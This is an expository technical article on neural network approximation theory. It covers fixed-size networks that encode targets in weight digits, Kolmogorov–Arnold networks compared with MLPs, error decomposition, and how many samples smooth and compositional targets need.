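Average error is easier to control. Cheng and colleagues replace the jumps in ϱ with ramps that get shorter further to the left. If the thresholds of the first layer are moved far enough left, the ramps take up as small a part of the cube as desired, and d + 1 units are again enough.

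### What one weight has to hold

Suppose the target lies between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than the largest change in any one input, and let ε = 0.1. Cheng and colleagues allow half of this error to come from the size of the cells, which gives M = 20. The point x = 1 counts as a separate part, so each axis has 21 parts and the network stores 21^d values, each rounded to a multiple of 1/32.

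| | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 3 | 11 |
| Weights and constants | 9 | 33 |
| Stored values of f | 441 | about 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Length of the threshold N | about 3,900 bits | about 7 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Length when N stores differences | about 1,000 bits | about 4 × 10¹³ bits |

The last row comes from a second activation function. Values at neighbouring grid points differ by at most 0.05, so the rounded values differ by at most two steps. Each difference therefore has five possible values and can be stored as one base-5 digit. The second activation function adds up the differences along a path from the corner of the cube to the right cell. Even so, for ten inputs a single weight takes up almost five terabytes.

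Cheng and colleagues tested the networks in exact arithmetic on functions of two and three variables. For one function of three variables and ε = 1/16, the network has four units and stores 2,000,376 values in a threshold of 42 million bits. Its largest error over 3,008 test points was 0.048. Locating the right part of the digit list took 55 hours of processor time, but the result can be reused for other targets. With differences, the threshold shrinks to 4.6 million bits and takes about 0.16 seconds to compute.

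For any network of fixed size, the number of bits needed to store the weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs d. Specifying an arbitrary Lipschitz function to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) bits (the metric entropy of the class), and a network of fixed size can hold those bits only in its weights. With ten inputs, counting the functions that have either a peak or a dip in each cell of a grid shows that some target needs weights totaling at least about a million bits for ε = 0.1, and about 8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or ten petabytes, for ε = 0.01.

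Fixing the number of units therefore moves the curse of dimensionality from the number of weights to the number of digits in them. Zhang, Shen and Yang called this the "curse of memory". Cheng and colleagues show that it affects every fixed-size network with rational weights, whatever its activation function. If the activation function is Hölder continuous, some weights must also be huge. Li, Shen, Yang and Zhang proved in 2026 that the logarithm of the largest weight then grows at least like ε^(−d) for Lipschitz targets, even if only the average error has to be small.

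The networks of Cheng and colleagues store one constant per cell, so they need about ε^(−d) bits even for smooth targets. This is wasteful because targets with s derivatives have a metric entropy of only about ε^(−d/s). It is an open question whether a fixed-size network can match that.

### Why training would not find the weights

In all these constructions, someone who already knows the target calculates the weights. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This fails immediately with ϱ, because ϱ is constant between its jumps, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists.

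A continuous version of ϱ has slopes, but they don't show how to change the threshold to improve the fit. In the example with two cells, the threshold 12 gives the values 1 and 2, while 13 gives 2 and 2, 14 gives 2 and 0, and 15 gives 0 and 2. In the network with 441 values, raising the stored value of the last cell by one step requires adding 441 to the threshold. Doing the same for the first cell requires adding about 10¹¹⁶⁶, and on the way the threshold passes through every combination of values for the other 440 cells. Double precision cannot store a number that large or adjust its last digits.

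The smooth activation function of Maiorov and Pinkus has a similar problem. As the threshold moves along the list, the unit computes one unrelated polynomial after another, so the error rises and falls without any trend towards the right polynomial.

Even if a method could find the weights, the small number of units would not prevent overfitting. Cheng and colleagues note that their networks can separate any finite set of points into two classes in every possible way, so their VC dimension, the size of the largest set that can be separated like this, is infinite. With ten inputs, eleven units can fit random labels on a million points as well as correct ones.

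## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Gradient descent cannot realistically find a weight that encodes an entire target function in its digits. Kolmogorov's formula instead encodes the target in its outer functions, and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) makes functions of this kind adjustable. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed these networks as an alternative to MLPs and reported much smaller errors on formulas from mathematics and physics. Researchers have since argued about how far this advantage extends and whether Kolmogorov's theorem is relevant to it.

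### Adjustable curves on the connections

In an MLP, each connection multiplies its input by a weight and each unit applies the same activation function. In a KAN, each connection applies its own univariate function, called an edge function, and the units only add. A list of layer sizes gives the network's shape. Kolmogorov's formula for two inputs is a KAN of shape [2, 5, 1], with ten edge functions in the first layer and five in the second.

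According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Ziming Liu knew of Poggio's 1989 objections but still spent about a week on prototypes with exactly two layers, a structure that the theorem nearly specifies. Igelnik and Parikh had built a similar two-layer network from adjustable cubic splines in 2003. The 2024 design differs mainly in allowing any number of layers and any number of units in each.

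The extra layers can keep the functions smooth. Consider

exp( sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²) ).

A KAN of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] can compute exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) with squares in the first layer, sines in the second and an exponential in the third. Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees that two layers are also enough, but Liu and colleagues point out that the functions in a two-layer network may not be smooth.

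Liu and colleagues use splines as edge functions. A spline of degree k divides an interval into G pieces, follows a polynomial of degree at most k on each piece, and keeps its first k − 1 derivatives continuous where the pieces meet. It is a weighted sum of G + k fixed bumps, and training adjusts the weights. Each bump covers at most k + 1 neighbouring pieces, so adjusting one weight changes the curve only locally. With cubic splines and five pieces, the spline on each connection has eight adjustable weights, whereas an MLP connection has one. Liu and colleagues also add a multiple of the SiLU function, x/(1 + e^(−x)), to each spline to make training easier.

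Once the error stops falling, one can refit each spline on a finer grid and continue training without adding units.

### A formula as a network

One of the test targets in the 2024 paper is exp(sin(πx) + y²), which needs a KAN of shape [2, 1, 1] with three edge functions. The first turns x into sin(πx) and the second turns y into y². The hidden unit adds the results, and the third edge function applies the exponential. At x = y = 0.5, the hidden unit adds 1 and 0.25, and the output is e^1.25, or about 3.49.

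Cubic splines can represent y² exactly but can only approximate the sine and the exponential. On the unit square with ten pieces per spline, a standard bound gives an error of at most 0.00013 for the sine and 0.00015 for the exponential. The exponential has a slope of up to 7.4 here, so it can magnify the sine's error to 0.00094. The network's total error is therefore at most about 0.0011, with 39 coefficients. Using twenty pieces per spline lowers the bound on the total error by a factor of 16, to 0.00007, with 69 coefficients.

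The product xy needs a KAN of shape [2, 2, 1]. One hidden unit computes x + y and the other x² + y². The output unit computes half the square of the first minus half the second. All six edge functions are polynomials of degree at most 2, so a KAN with cubic splines can represent xy exactly, which no finite network of logistic units or ReLUs can do.

### Three claims

Kolmogorov's theorem implies that a KAN of shape [d, 2d + 1, 1] can exactly represent any continuous target if its edge functions can be any continuous functions. This supports building networks from only univariate functions and addition, but it doesn't support using splines as the univariate functions. For Lipschitz targets of ten variables, the outer functions generally have a Hölder exponent of at most 1/10. The error of a spline approximation with G pieces then shrinks only about as fast as G^(−1/10), so an error of 0.1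 would take about 10¹⁰ pieces.

The approximation theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes much more about the target. It applies only if the target already equals a KAN of some finite shape whose edge functions have k + 1 continuous derivatives. Replacing those functions with splines of degree k on G pieces then gives a uniform error of at most

C / G^(k+1),

which is C/G⁴ for cubic splines. The proof replaces the edge functions one layer at a time. Each replacement adds an error of order 1/G^(k+1), which the later layers magnify by at most a fixed factor, as the exponential did above. This is the claim that justifies splines and grid refinement. It also gives a reason for the extra layers, since more targets may have a smooth form if the form can be deeper.

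The number of inputs d does not affect the exponent, but it can affect C, which depends on the target and on the chosen form. For example, if every unit adds ten edge functions with slopes of up to 2, an error in all the units of one layer can grow twentyfold in the next and 8,000-fold over three layers. Liu and colleagues left the question of how C depends on d for future work.

A KAN trained on a computer uses splines with finitely many pieces, so it computes a piecewise polynomial function. The target exp(sin(πx) + y²) does not coincide with a polynomial on any region, so a finite spline KAN can approximate it but never equal it. In this respect trained KANs are like Cybenko's networks, even though they are named after a theorem about exact representation.

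Many target functions cannot be written exactly as a finite KAN with smooth edge functions. Edge functions have one variable, so with four derivatives their ratio of derivatives to variables is 4. A target with ten variables and 39 continuous derivatives has a ratio of 3.9. Because this ratio is lower, Vitushkin's theorem implies that some such targets do not equal any finite KAN with these edge functions. The approximation theorem gives no guarantee for those targets.

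### Universality without a smooth form

KANs can still approximate every continuous target. Ismailov (2026), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, notes that the 2024 theorem does not establish this, because it covers only targets that already have a smooth form. He considers KANs in which every edge function is either a straight line or one fixed continuous function σ. With unlimited depth, these networks are dense if and only if σ is not a straight line. With exactly two hidden layers, they are dense if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

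A KAN with two hidden layers can copy any MLP with one hidden layer and activation function σ. The KAN's first layer uses linear functions to form the weighted sums, the second applies σ, and the last multiplies by the output weights and adds the results. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, the theorem of Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken shows that such MLPs can approximate any continuous function on a compact set as closely as desired, so KANs can too.

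If σ is a polynomial, the proof uses depth. For σ(t) = t³,

t² = ( (t + 1)³ − t³ − 3t − 1 ) / 3,

so a small KAN can square a number. With squares and addition it can multiply, and so compute every polynomial in the inputs, which is enough for density. With a fixed number of layers, the degree of these polynomials would have a limit, as it does in an MLP with one hidden layer. An MLP with cubing units gains from depth in the same way, so this advantage does not come from placing functions on connections.

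Spline KANs are therefore universal even with a fixed degree and grid, provided that some allowed edge function is not a straight line. Refining the grid or adding layers can increase accuracy.

Ismailov then reduces the set of edge functions further. If σ is not a polynomial, the straight lines 0, 1, t, −t and t/2 are enough. To multiply by 5/8, for example, the network halves t three times and adds five copies of the result. Such a network has no adjustable numbers, so it can be fitted to a target only by choosing its connections and the function on each one. Ismailov's theorem does not bound the size of these networks.

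### Translating between KANs and MLPs

Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, proved that MLPs and KANs can each represent the other. A ReLU is a spline of degree 1 with two pieces, so a ReLU MLP of width W and depth L can be written as a KAN of width W, depth at most 2L and grid size 2, as summarised in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025).

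In the other direction, the MLP needs a power of the ReLU as its activation function. Each bump of a spline of degree k is a combination of at most k + 2 shifted copies of max(0, t)^k. For k = 1,

max(0, t) − 2 max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2)

rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. An MLP with activation function max(0, t)³ can therefore equal any KAN with cubic splines.

According to Wang and colleagues, translating a KAN into an MLP increases the number of parameters by a factor of the grid size, but the increase depends on how one counts them. Between two layers of ten units, a KAN with cubic splines and five pieces has 100 edge functions and 800 coefficients. Wang and colleagues' translation uses 1,200 units for these functions, and a weight matrix between two layers of this size has 1.44 million entries. Most of these entries repeat a few numbers, because the original network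 had only ten units in each layer. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, count every entry and bound the MLP's size by a constant times the square of the KAN's. If one counts only the nonzero parameters, a translation in *PowerMLP* (2024) keeps the number the same.

An MLP with the right activation function can therefore compute any function that a finite spline KAN can. The two architectures differ in size, speed and the solutions that training finds.

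### The cost for general targets

For targets with n bounded derivatives, Wang and colleagues use the translation from MLPs to show that KANs with P parameters reach an error of order P^(−2n/d). This is faster than the P^(−n/d) limit that applies when the parameters must depend continuously on the target. At this rate, reaching an error of ε = 0.01 with ten inputs and one derivative still takes about 10¹⁰ parameters, ignoring constants.

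An upper bound like this does not rule out a better KAN. Ni and colleagues rule out any escape from the curse of dimensionality for these targets, whatever the depth:

1. Place a grid of points in the cube, and at each point put either a bump of height 3ε or nothing. If the grid is coarse enough, all these targets have derivatives within the bounds.
2. A network within ε of such a target is above 1.5ε at the points with a bump and below it at the others. An architecture that can approximate all the targets can therefore separate the points into two classes in every possible way.
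3. An MLP with W parameters and a power of the ReLU as its activation function can do this for at most a constant times W² points. So W must grow at least like the square root of the number of points.
4. The translation turns a KAN with P parameters into an MLP with at most a constant times P² parameters, so P must grow at least like the fourth root of the number of points.

The number of points grows exponentially with d, so P does too. For one bounded derivative and ε = 0.01, each additional input multiplies the lower bound on P by about 1.7, so the bound is of order 10²³ for 100 inputs. The fourth root probably makes the bound weaker than it needs to be for KANs, because squaring the parameter count allows for many MLPs that correspond to no KAN. The theorem covers splines with any grid, but not edge functions that include the SiLU term.

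MLPs can also avoid exponential growth if the target has a suitable form. Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio proved in 2017 that if the target is a tree of two-variable functions, an MLP with matching connections needs about (d − 1) ε^(−2/n) units. For eight inputs, two derivatives and ε = 0.01, this is 700 units, ignoring constants, compared with 10⁸ for targets in general. In their 2026 survey, Mukherjee and Talukdar found no definitive answer to how KANs and MLPs compare in approximation rates and parameter efficiency.

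### The first experiments

Liu and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs on five formulas with known smooth forms, including xy, exp(sin(πx) + y²) and a function of 100 variables. Both used the same optimiser, LBFGS. The KANs' error fell at close to the predicted rate, in inverse proportion to the fourth power of the number of parameters. The MLPs' error fell more slowly and then levelled off.

Liu and colleagues also solved a Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the electric potential around a set of charges. A KAN with two layers and width 10 reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷ with about 100 parameters. An MLP with four layers of width 100 reached about 10⁻⁵ with about 10,000 parameters. KANs also did better on special functions from mathematical physics. On the Feynman data set, a collection of formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, KANs and MLPs performed comparably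 on average. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their KANs typically trained ten times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters.

Ni and colleagues returned to four of the five formulas to find out whether the MLPs' poor results came from the architecture or from training. They built cubic-spline KANs directly from the known formulas, without gradient descent, and translated them into MLPs with the activation function max(0, t)³. The MLPs computed the same functions as the KANs, so they had the same errors. For two of the targets, up to 200 steps of further training lowered the error. So MLPs with low error exist for these targets, though they have more parameters than the KANs. But Ni and colleagues supplied the decomposition themselves, so the test does not show that an MLP could find it from data.

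### Comparisons at equal cost

Within three months, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) published the first broad comparison at matched sizes, *KAN or MLP*. They trained many networks of each kind and compared the best results at equal numbers of parameters, and again at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. The two comparisons differ because a KAN uses more operations per parameter to evaluate its splines. By their formulas, a connection with a cubic spline on five pieces has 11 parameters and takes 262 operations, or about 24 per parameter, compared with about two per parameter for an MLP.

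MLPs did better on six of eight standard machine-learning data sets, all eight image data sets and both audio data sets. They also did better on one of the two text data sets, and the result on the other was unclear. With the same number of parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight formulas. With the same number of operations, the two were about level, with KANs ahead on two formulas and behind on one.

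Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs adjustable splines as activation functions. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. In a related test on other data, networks with a spline on every connection performed about the same as networks with a spline on every unit. Most of the KANs' advantage on formulas therefore seems to come from the splines, whether they are on the connections or the units.

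Liu and colleagues trained networks on successive stretches of a one-dimensional function and found that KANs still fit the earlier stretches. This is plausible for one-dimensional splines, because new data changes only nearby coefficients. Yu and colleagues tested this claim on image classification by training networks on the digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. With about 400,000 parameters, the KAN ended with 95 percent accuracy on the last group and 0 percent on the other two. The MLP ended with 74 and 65 percent on the earlier groups and 88 percent on the last. A likely reason is that the same pixel values occur in images of every digit, so each new group overwrites the same KAN coefficients.

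These were small networks from the first months of KAN research, but later work has mostly refined the results. Ni and colleagues tested targets that are sums of 4, 16 or 64 ridge functions, each using s of the inputs, so a larger s mixes the inputs more. When the ridge functions were squares of weighted sums and the targets had 16 inputs, KANs were far ahead of MLPs at moderate network sizes for s = 1. Their lead shrank sharply for larger s, and MLPs generally did better at the smallest sizes. At the largest sizes KANs did better in every case shown, perhaps because a cubic spline can represent a square exactly, while none of the MLPs' four activation functions can. Results for other ridge functions differed.

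A KAN needs more parameters than an MLP to compute weighted sums of its inputs, because it has a curve on each connection where an MLP has a single weight. Sixteen weighted sums of sixteen inputs take 256 weights in an MLP. A KAN with eight coefficients per connection uses 2,048 parameters for the same sums, even though each of its 256 curves is only a straight line.

The same drawback appears on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Ni and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the true labels and on random ones.

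| Parameters, at most | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, MLP: accuracy on new images | 87.5% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| True labels, KAN: accuracy on new images | 54.8% | 89.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Random labels, MLP: accuracy on training images | 11.7% | 18.2% | 47.6% | 100.0% |
| Random labels, KAN: accuracy on training images | 12.3% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 19.4% |

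With one hidden layer and 500,000 parameters, an MLP can have 628 hidden units, while a KAN with eight coefficients per connection can have 78. The KANs did worse than the MLPs on random labels, which test memorization. Poor memorization is not in itself a fault in a network used for prediction, but the KANs also did worse on the true labels, by the widest margin at the smallest parameter counts.

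The best recent evidence for KANs concerns small samples. *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues, 2026) compared KANs and MLPs with matched numbers of parameters on 27 Feynman equations. With 50 training points, the best KANs had a mean normalised error of 0.163, against 0.200 for the MLPs. With 1,000 points, the errors were 0.060 and 0.127. On simple control tasks learned by trial and error, such as balancing a pole on a cart, KANs needed about 40 percent fewer samples than MLPs to reach similar performance. Their average lead peaked at about 42 percent after 2,250 episodes and shrank to 7.5 percent by the end of training. Random noise in the rewards did not change this pattern.

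The MLPs in this study used only ReLU and sigmoid activation functions, so the study does not test whether splines inside an MLP would have closed the gap. Riehl and colleagues mention a 2025 comparison by Farhad Pourkamali-Anaraki in which MLPs with individually adjustable activation functions beat KANs on a few hundred samples.

In applications, how KANs compare with MLPs depends on whether network size is taken into account. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, but the KAN was much smaller and faster to train. Shrinking the MLP to a comparable size removed its lead. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compares the two on 12 classification data sets without matching their sizes. The KANs had about 16 times as many parameters as the MLPs and took more than 30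 seconds to train, while the MLPs rarely took more than five. The KANs also often needed over 100 milliseconds to produce an answer, while the MLPs needed three.

### Kolmogorov-like structure in ordinary networks

MLPs might also learn a structure like Kolmogorov's construction without being designed to. Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, looked for signs of this in ordinary networks with one hidden layer. They trained networks of 32 hidden units on small functions of three variables, such as XOR (which is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds) and random Boolean functions.

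They examined the Jacobian, a table of the slope of every hidden unit with respect to every input at a given point. Kolmogorov's inner functions are staircases, flat on the boxes and steep in the gaps, which gives their Jacobian an unusual pattern. *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks* (2025) lists the signs that Freedman and Mulligan found in trained MLPs:

- At a typical point, many hidden units barely respond to any input, and which units these are changes from point to point.
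- Most determinants of square blocks of the Jacobian are close to zero, while a few are very large.
- The pattern belongs to the individual hidden units, and a random rotation of the hidden layer destroys it.

Training often produced this geometry, though not for every target and network size. Nobody claims that the slopes become exactly zero. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes the evidence as approximate patterns that are stronger after training than at the random starting weights.

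That comparison is necessary because a ReLU that is off has zero slope, and a sigmoid far from its threshold has nearly zero slope. Even a clear increase during training could have another cause, since Boolean targets are constant over large regions and fitting them may be enough to flatten many units. Kolmogorov's inner functions are also the same for every target, while each of these hidden layers learned from only one. Freedman and Mulligan's evidence therefore supports a resemblance in local shape, which they hope to use to speed up training, but it does not show that MLPs find anything like a universal set of inner functions.

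### Does the theorem explain the results?

Proponents accept that Kolmogorov's own functions are too rough to learn. They argue, according to *Singularity Formation* (2026), that a network doesn't need to handle every continuous function, because most functions in science and daily life are smooth and combine a few variables at a time. Such functions may have smooth representations, especially in networks with more than two layers. This is consistent with the experiments on formulas, where KANs find good approximations with few parameters when a small, smooth representation exists, and the error falls at about the rate that the approximation theorem predicts.

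But this explanation depends on the smooth form, which Kolmogorov's theorem does not provide. MLPs benefit from similar structure, as the result for trees of two-variable functions shows. The theorem also gives no reason to put a separate curve on each connection, since Sprecher's version needs only one inner function for the whole network. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the position of the splines makes little difference.

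Part of KANs' advantage may come from their use of splines. MLPs tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a target first and rapid oscillations much later. Wang and colleagues found that KANs have less of this bias, which helps with oscillating formulas but could also make a KAN quicker to fit noise. This explanation depends on the local bumps that make up a spline, not on Kolmogorov's theorem.

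## Fitting a function of ten variables from noisy samples

A factory wants to predict the quality of its product from the settings of ten controls. It has n past measurements, each consisting of a setting x and a measured quality y = f(x) + noise, where the target f(x) is the average quality at that setting. The constructions so far all calculated a network's weights from f, but here f is unknown. A training algorithm has to choose the weights from the n samples alone, and the resulting network should predict well at new settings.

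### Three sources of error

Let a network's true error be its average squared error on new measurements, and its training error the same average over the n samples. Because of the noise, even f has a true error above zero. A network's excess over that minimum is the average squared gap between the network and f. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, split the excess of a trained network into three parts:

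- The approximation error is the excess of the best network of the chosen size.
- The statistical error arises because n noisy samples give only an estimate of the true error.
- The optimisation error is the amount by which training misses the lowest training error possible at that size.

Suppose that for every network of the chosen size, the training error and the true error differ by at most Δ. Let h be the trained network, and suppose its training error is within δ of the lowest that any network of that size can reach. Let g be any other network of the same size.

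1. The true error of h is at most its training error plus Δ.
2. The training error of h is at most that of g plus δ.
3. The training error of g is at most its true error plus Δ.

The true error of h is therefore at most that of g plus 2Δ + δ, and taking g to be the best network gives the three parts. Training only has to fit the samples about as well as g does, so it does not have to find g itself.

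Cybenko's theorem guarantees that the approximation error can be as small as one likes if N is large enough. Kolmogorov's formula, with freely chosen outer functions, makes it zero. Neither theorem limits Δ or δ, and exact representation makes Δ worse. The formula can represent every continuous function, including one that passes through all n noisy measurements and is off by 10 almost everywhere else. That function has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least about 100, however large n is.

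A test error, such as those in the comparisons of KANs and MLPs, includes all three parts, so we cannot tell from it alone which part differs between two networks.

### The best network size is finite

For targets in his smaller class, Barron's 1993 theorem bounds the approximation error by a multiple of C²/N, where C measures how strongly the target oscillates. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the statistical error. If training finds the lowest training error, the average squared gap between the network and f is at most of order

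C²/N + (Nd/n) ln n.

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second rises. For ten inputs, C = 1 and a million samples, ignoring constant factors, the terms are:

| Hidden units N | Approximation term | Statistical term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 85 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.138 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

The bound is lowest at about 85 units, where the approximation and statistical terms are equal. Driving the approximation term to zero would require ever larger networks, and the statistical term would then grow without limit. The best N grows with the amount of data. With 100 million samples it is about 740 and the bound falls to 0.0027, but half of that is still approximation error.

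The statistical term comes from counting networks. Barron rounds the weights to a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of networks. The logarithm of that number is about Nd ln n, because a network has roughly Nd weights. Having more networks to choose from makes it more likely that one fits the noise by chance, and having more samples makes this less likely.

One has to know C to choose N this way. Barron shows that a training method can instead choose N from the data by adding a penalty for complexity to the training error, and the bound keeps the same order.

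Error bounds based on the number of weights are not useful for networks with more weights than samples. Jiao and colleagues review newer bounds that assume a limit on the size of the weights instead of their number, so these bounds apply to networks of any width. The trade-off remains, because a tighter limit on the weights lowers the statistical error but excludes some good approximations.

### How many samples smooth targets need

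Charles Stone found in 1982 how fast the error can fall for targets with s bounded derivatives. With n noisy samples, the best root-mean-square error that any method can guarantee for all such targets is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about

n = ε^(−(2 + d/s))

samples. Poggio and Girosi worked out four cases for ε = 0.05 in their 1989 memo. The table adds a fifth, for one derivative.

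| Inputs d | Derivatives s | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20³ = 8,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 20¹² ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 2 | 20⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 10 | 20³ = 8,000 |
| 10 | no limit | 20² = 400 |

The formula multiplies the number of values needed to describe the target by the number of samples needed to estimate each value. Describing the target to within ε takes about ε^(−d/s) values, as in the metric entropy. Estimating each one to within ε takes about ε^(−2) samples, because averaging m noisy measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √m. For ten inputs, two derivatives and ε = 0.05, that is 3.2 million values with 400 samples each.

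These counts ignore constant factors, which can be very large. Poggio and Girosi wrote that 8,000 samples would be enough for a function with ten inputs and ten derivatives. Stone's rate comes from fitting a polynomial to the samples in each small region, and with ten derivatives the polynomial has degree 9. Such a polynomial in ten variables has 92,378 coefficients, so 8,000 samples are too few to determine even one polynomial.

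Stone's rate is a limit for every method, so a network based on Kolmogorov's formula cannot beat it either. The formula replaces a function of ten variables with functions of one variable, but these can be much less smooth. If f has only one derivative, the outer functions generally have a Hölder exponent of at most 1/10. Putting d = 1 and s = 1/10 into Stone's formula gives an exponent of 2 + 10 = 12, the same as for d = 10 and s = 1. Learning one such outer function therefore also takes 20¹² samples.

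The guarantee is better for targets in Barron's class. With ten inputs and C = 1, his bound on the root-mean-square error falls to 0.05 at about 120 million samples and 800 hidden units, again ignoring constants. This advantage disappears when C is very large, as it is for many products of ten functions that each depend on a different input.

### Why small changes should have small effects

Averaging 400 measurements helps only if f has nearly the same value at all 400 settings. In Kolmogorov's formula, averaging samples that give an outer function nearby arguments would mix values of f from opposite ends of the cube.

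The fitted function should also change little when the labels change. Suppose two settings differ by 0.001 in one control and noise makes their measured qualities differ by 0.5. A function that matches both labels exactly has a slope of at least 500 somewhere between them. A network with as many hidden units as samples can always match the labels, but it then fits the noise too.

Barron's approximation theorem holds for every sigmoidal activation function, even one with jumps, but his statistical bound also requires the activation function to have a bounded slope. Otherwise, rounding the weights to a grid could change the network's output a great deal. With the activation functions that list digits or polynomials, no grid of practical size represents all the networks, so the counting argument gives no useful bound.

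### A small network that samples cannot reveal

Even without noise, samples may not be enough to recover a very small network. Consider a pyramid with its peak at a point p:

max(0, 0.05 − |x₁ − p₁| − … − |x₁₀ − p₁₀|).

A ReLU network with 20 units in the first hidden layer and one in the second computes the pyramid exactly. The pyramid is zero except where the distances from its center along the ten coordinates add up to less than 0.05. If no sample falls in that region, every label is 0, and the samples fit the pyramid and its upside-down copy equally well. Whatever function a method returns, its uniform error is at least 0.05 for one of the two.

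Ruling this out requires every point of the cube to lie in such a region around some sample. Each region has a volume of 0.1¹⁰/10!, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, so covering the cube takes at least 3.6 × 10¹⁶ samples. Although the network represents the target exactly with 21 hidden units, no realistic number of samples guarantees a uniform error below 0.05.

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, proved a general version. They consider targets with d inputs that ReLU networks with W weights can approximate to within W^(−α) for every W. Even if α is very large, so that tiny networks are enough, no method using n noise-free samples can guarantee a uniform error that falls faster than about n^(−1/d). For the root-mean-square error, the limit is about n^(−1/2−1/d), or n^(−0.6) for ten inputs, which is much less severe because narrow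 pyramids hardly affect an average.

### Existence and training

Bottou and Bousquet argue in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that there is little point in minimising the training error very accurately, because it only estimates the true error. In the example with a million samples, the statistical term is 0.012, so reducing the optimisation error δ from 0.001 to 0.00001 hardly changes the total.

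When computing time is the limit, stopping early leaves time to process more samples. Bottou and Bousquet's analysis found that, for models whose output depends linearly on the weights and whose training error has a single minimum, methods that update the weights after each sample were the slowest to minimise the training error but the fastest to reach a given true error.

With adjustable hidden weights, the training error can have many local minima, and δ may be large. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022), Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given data set exactly is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and many variables has a real solution. Most researchers believe that this problem is harder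 than the NP-complete problems. The result extends to ten inputs, because the data points can all lie in a plane.

Some data sets of whole numbers have been proved to have an exact fit only with irrational weights. A computer that stores each weight to finitely many digits cannot represent these weights exactly, even though the network exists.

These worst-case results concern exact fits with fewer hidden units than samples, and they do not rule out approximate fits. Bertschinger and colleagues note that gradient descent routinely trains networks with millions of units, and know of no direct consequence of the results for how well a trained network predicts new data.

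Proofs that cover all three parts of the error exist for special designs. Jiao and colleagues give one for a network made of many small subnetworks side by side, trained by a version of gradient descent that keeps the weights within set limits. The proof compares the trained network with an explicitly constructed approximating network, which serves as g in the three steps above, so approximation theory is useful here even if training never finds the constructed weights. Jiao and colleagues list proofs that don't depend on a particular architecture or training rule as future work.

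Training can also reach a good fit with a different solution from the known one. On the website Picbreeder, people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, while an evolutionary algorithm changes the small networks that draw them. Some of these networks have a clear internal structure, such as a unit that controls one feature of a skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of such a network, reset most of its weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. Some of the structure returned, including left-right symmetry, but training never reached the original solution.

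The structure score comes from changing one weight at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still shows the same object. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and was lower in shallower and deeper networks. The networks are tiny and the AI model's judgments are imperfect, but the original network is itself a structured solution, so the lack of structure after training cannot be a failure of approximation.

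### Targets made of simple parts

The 1.3 billion samples needed for ten inputs and two derivatives are too many for most purposes. Yet networks learn tasks with thousands of inputs, so the targets in those tasks must have more structure than smoothness alone. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this structure is compositional sparsity, meaning that the target combines a moderate number of functions that each have only a few inputs. Poggio is a coauthor, but in 1989 he and Girosi saw no reason to think that functions suited to several layers of their units form "a large and interesting class".

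Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Benedikt Bauer and Michael Kohler on deep networks fitted to noisy data. When the target is composed of parts, the rate at which the error falls depends on the number of inputs of each part, not on d. Schmidt-Hieber proved a related result in 2020. If a target of ten variables consists of two-input parts with two derivatives each, Stone's formula applies with d = 2, and the number of samples needed falls from 1.3 billion to 8,000, ignoring constants.

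Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate in time polynomial in d is compositionally sparse, because the calculation can be written as a circuit with a polynomial number of simple gates, each with a few inputs. These functions include nearly every target anyone would want to learn.

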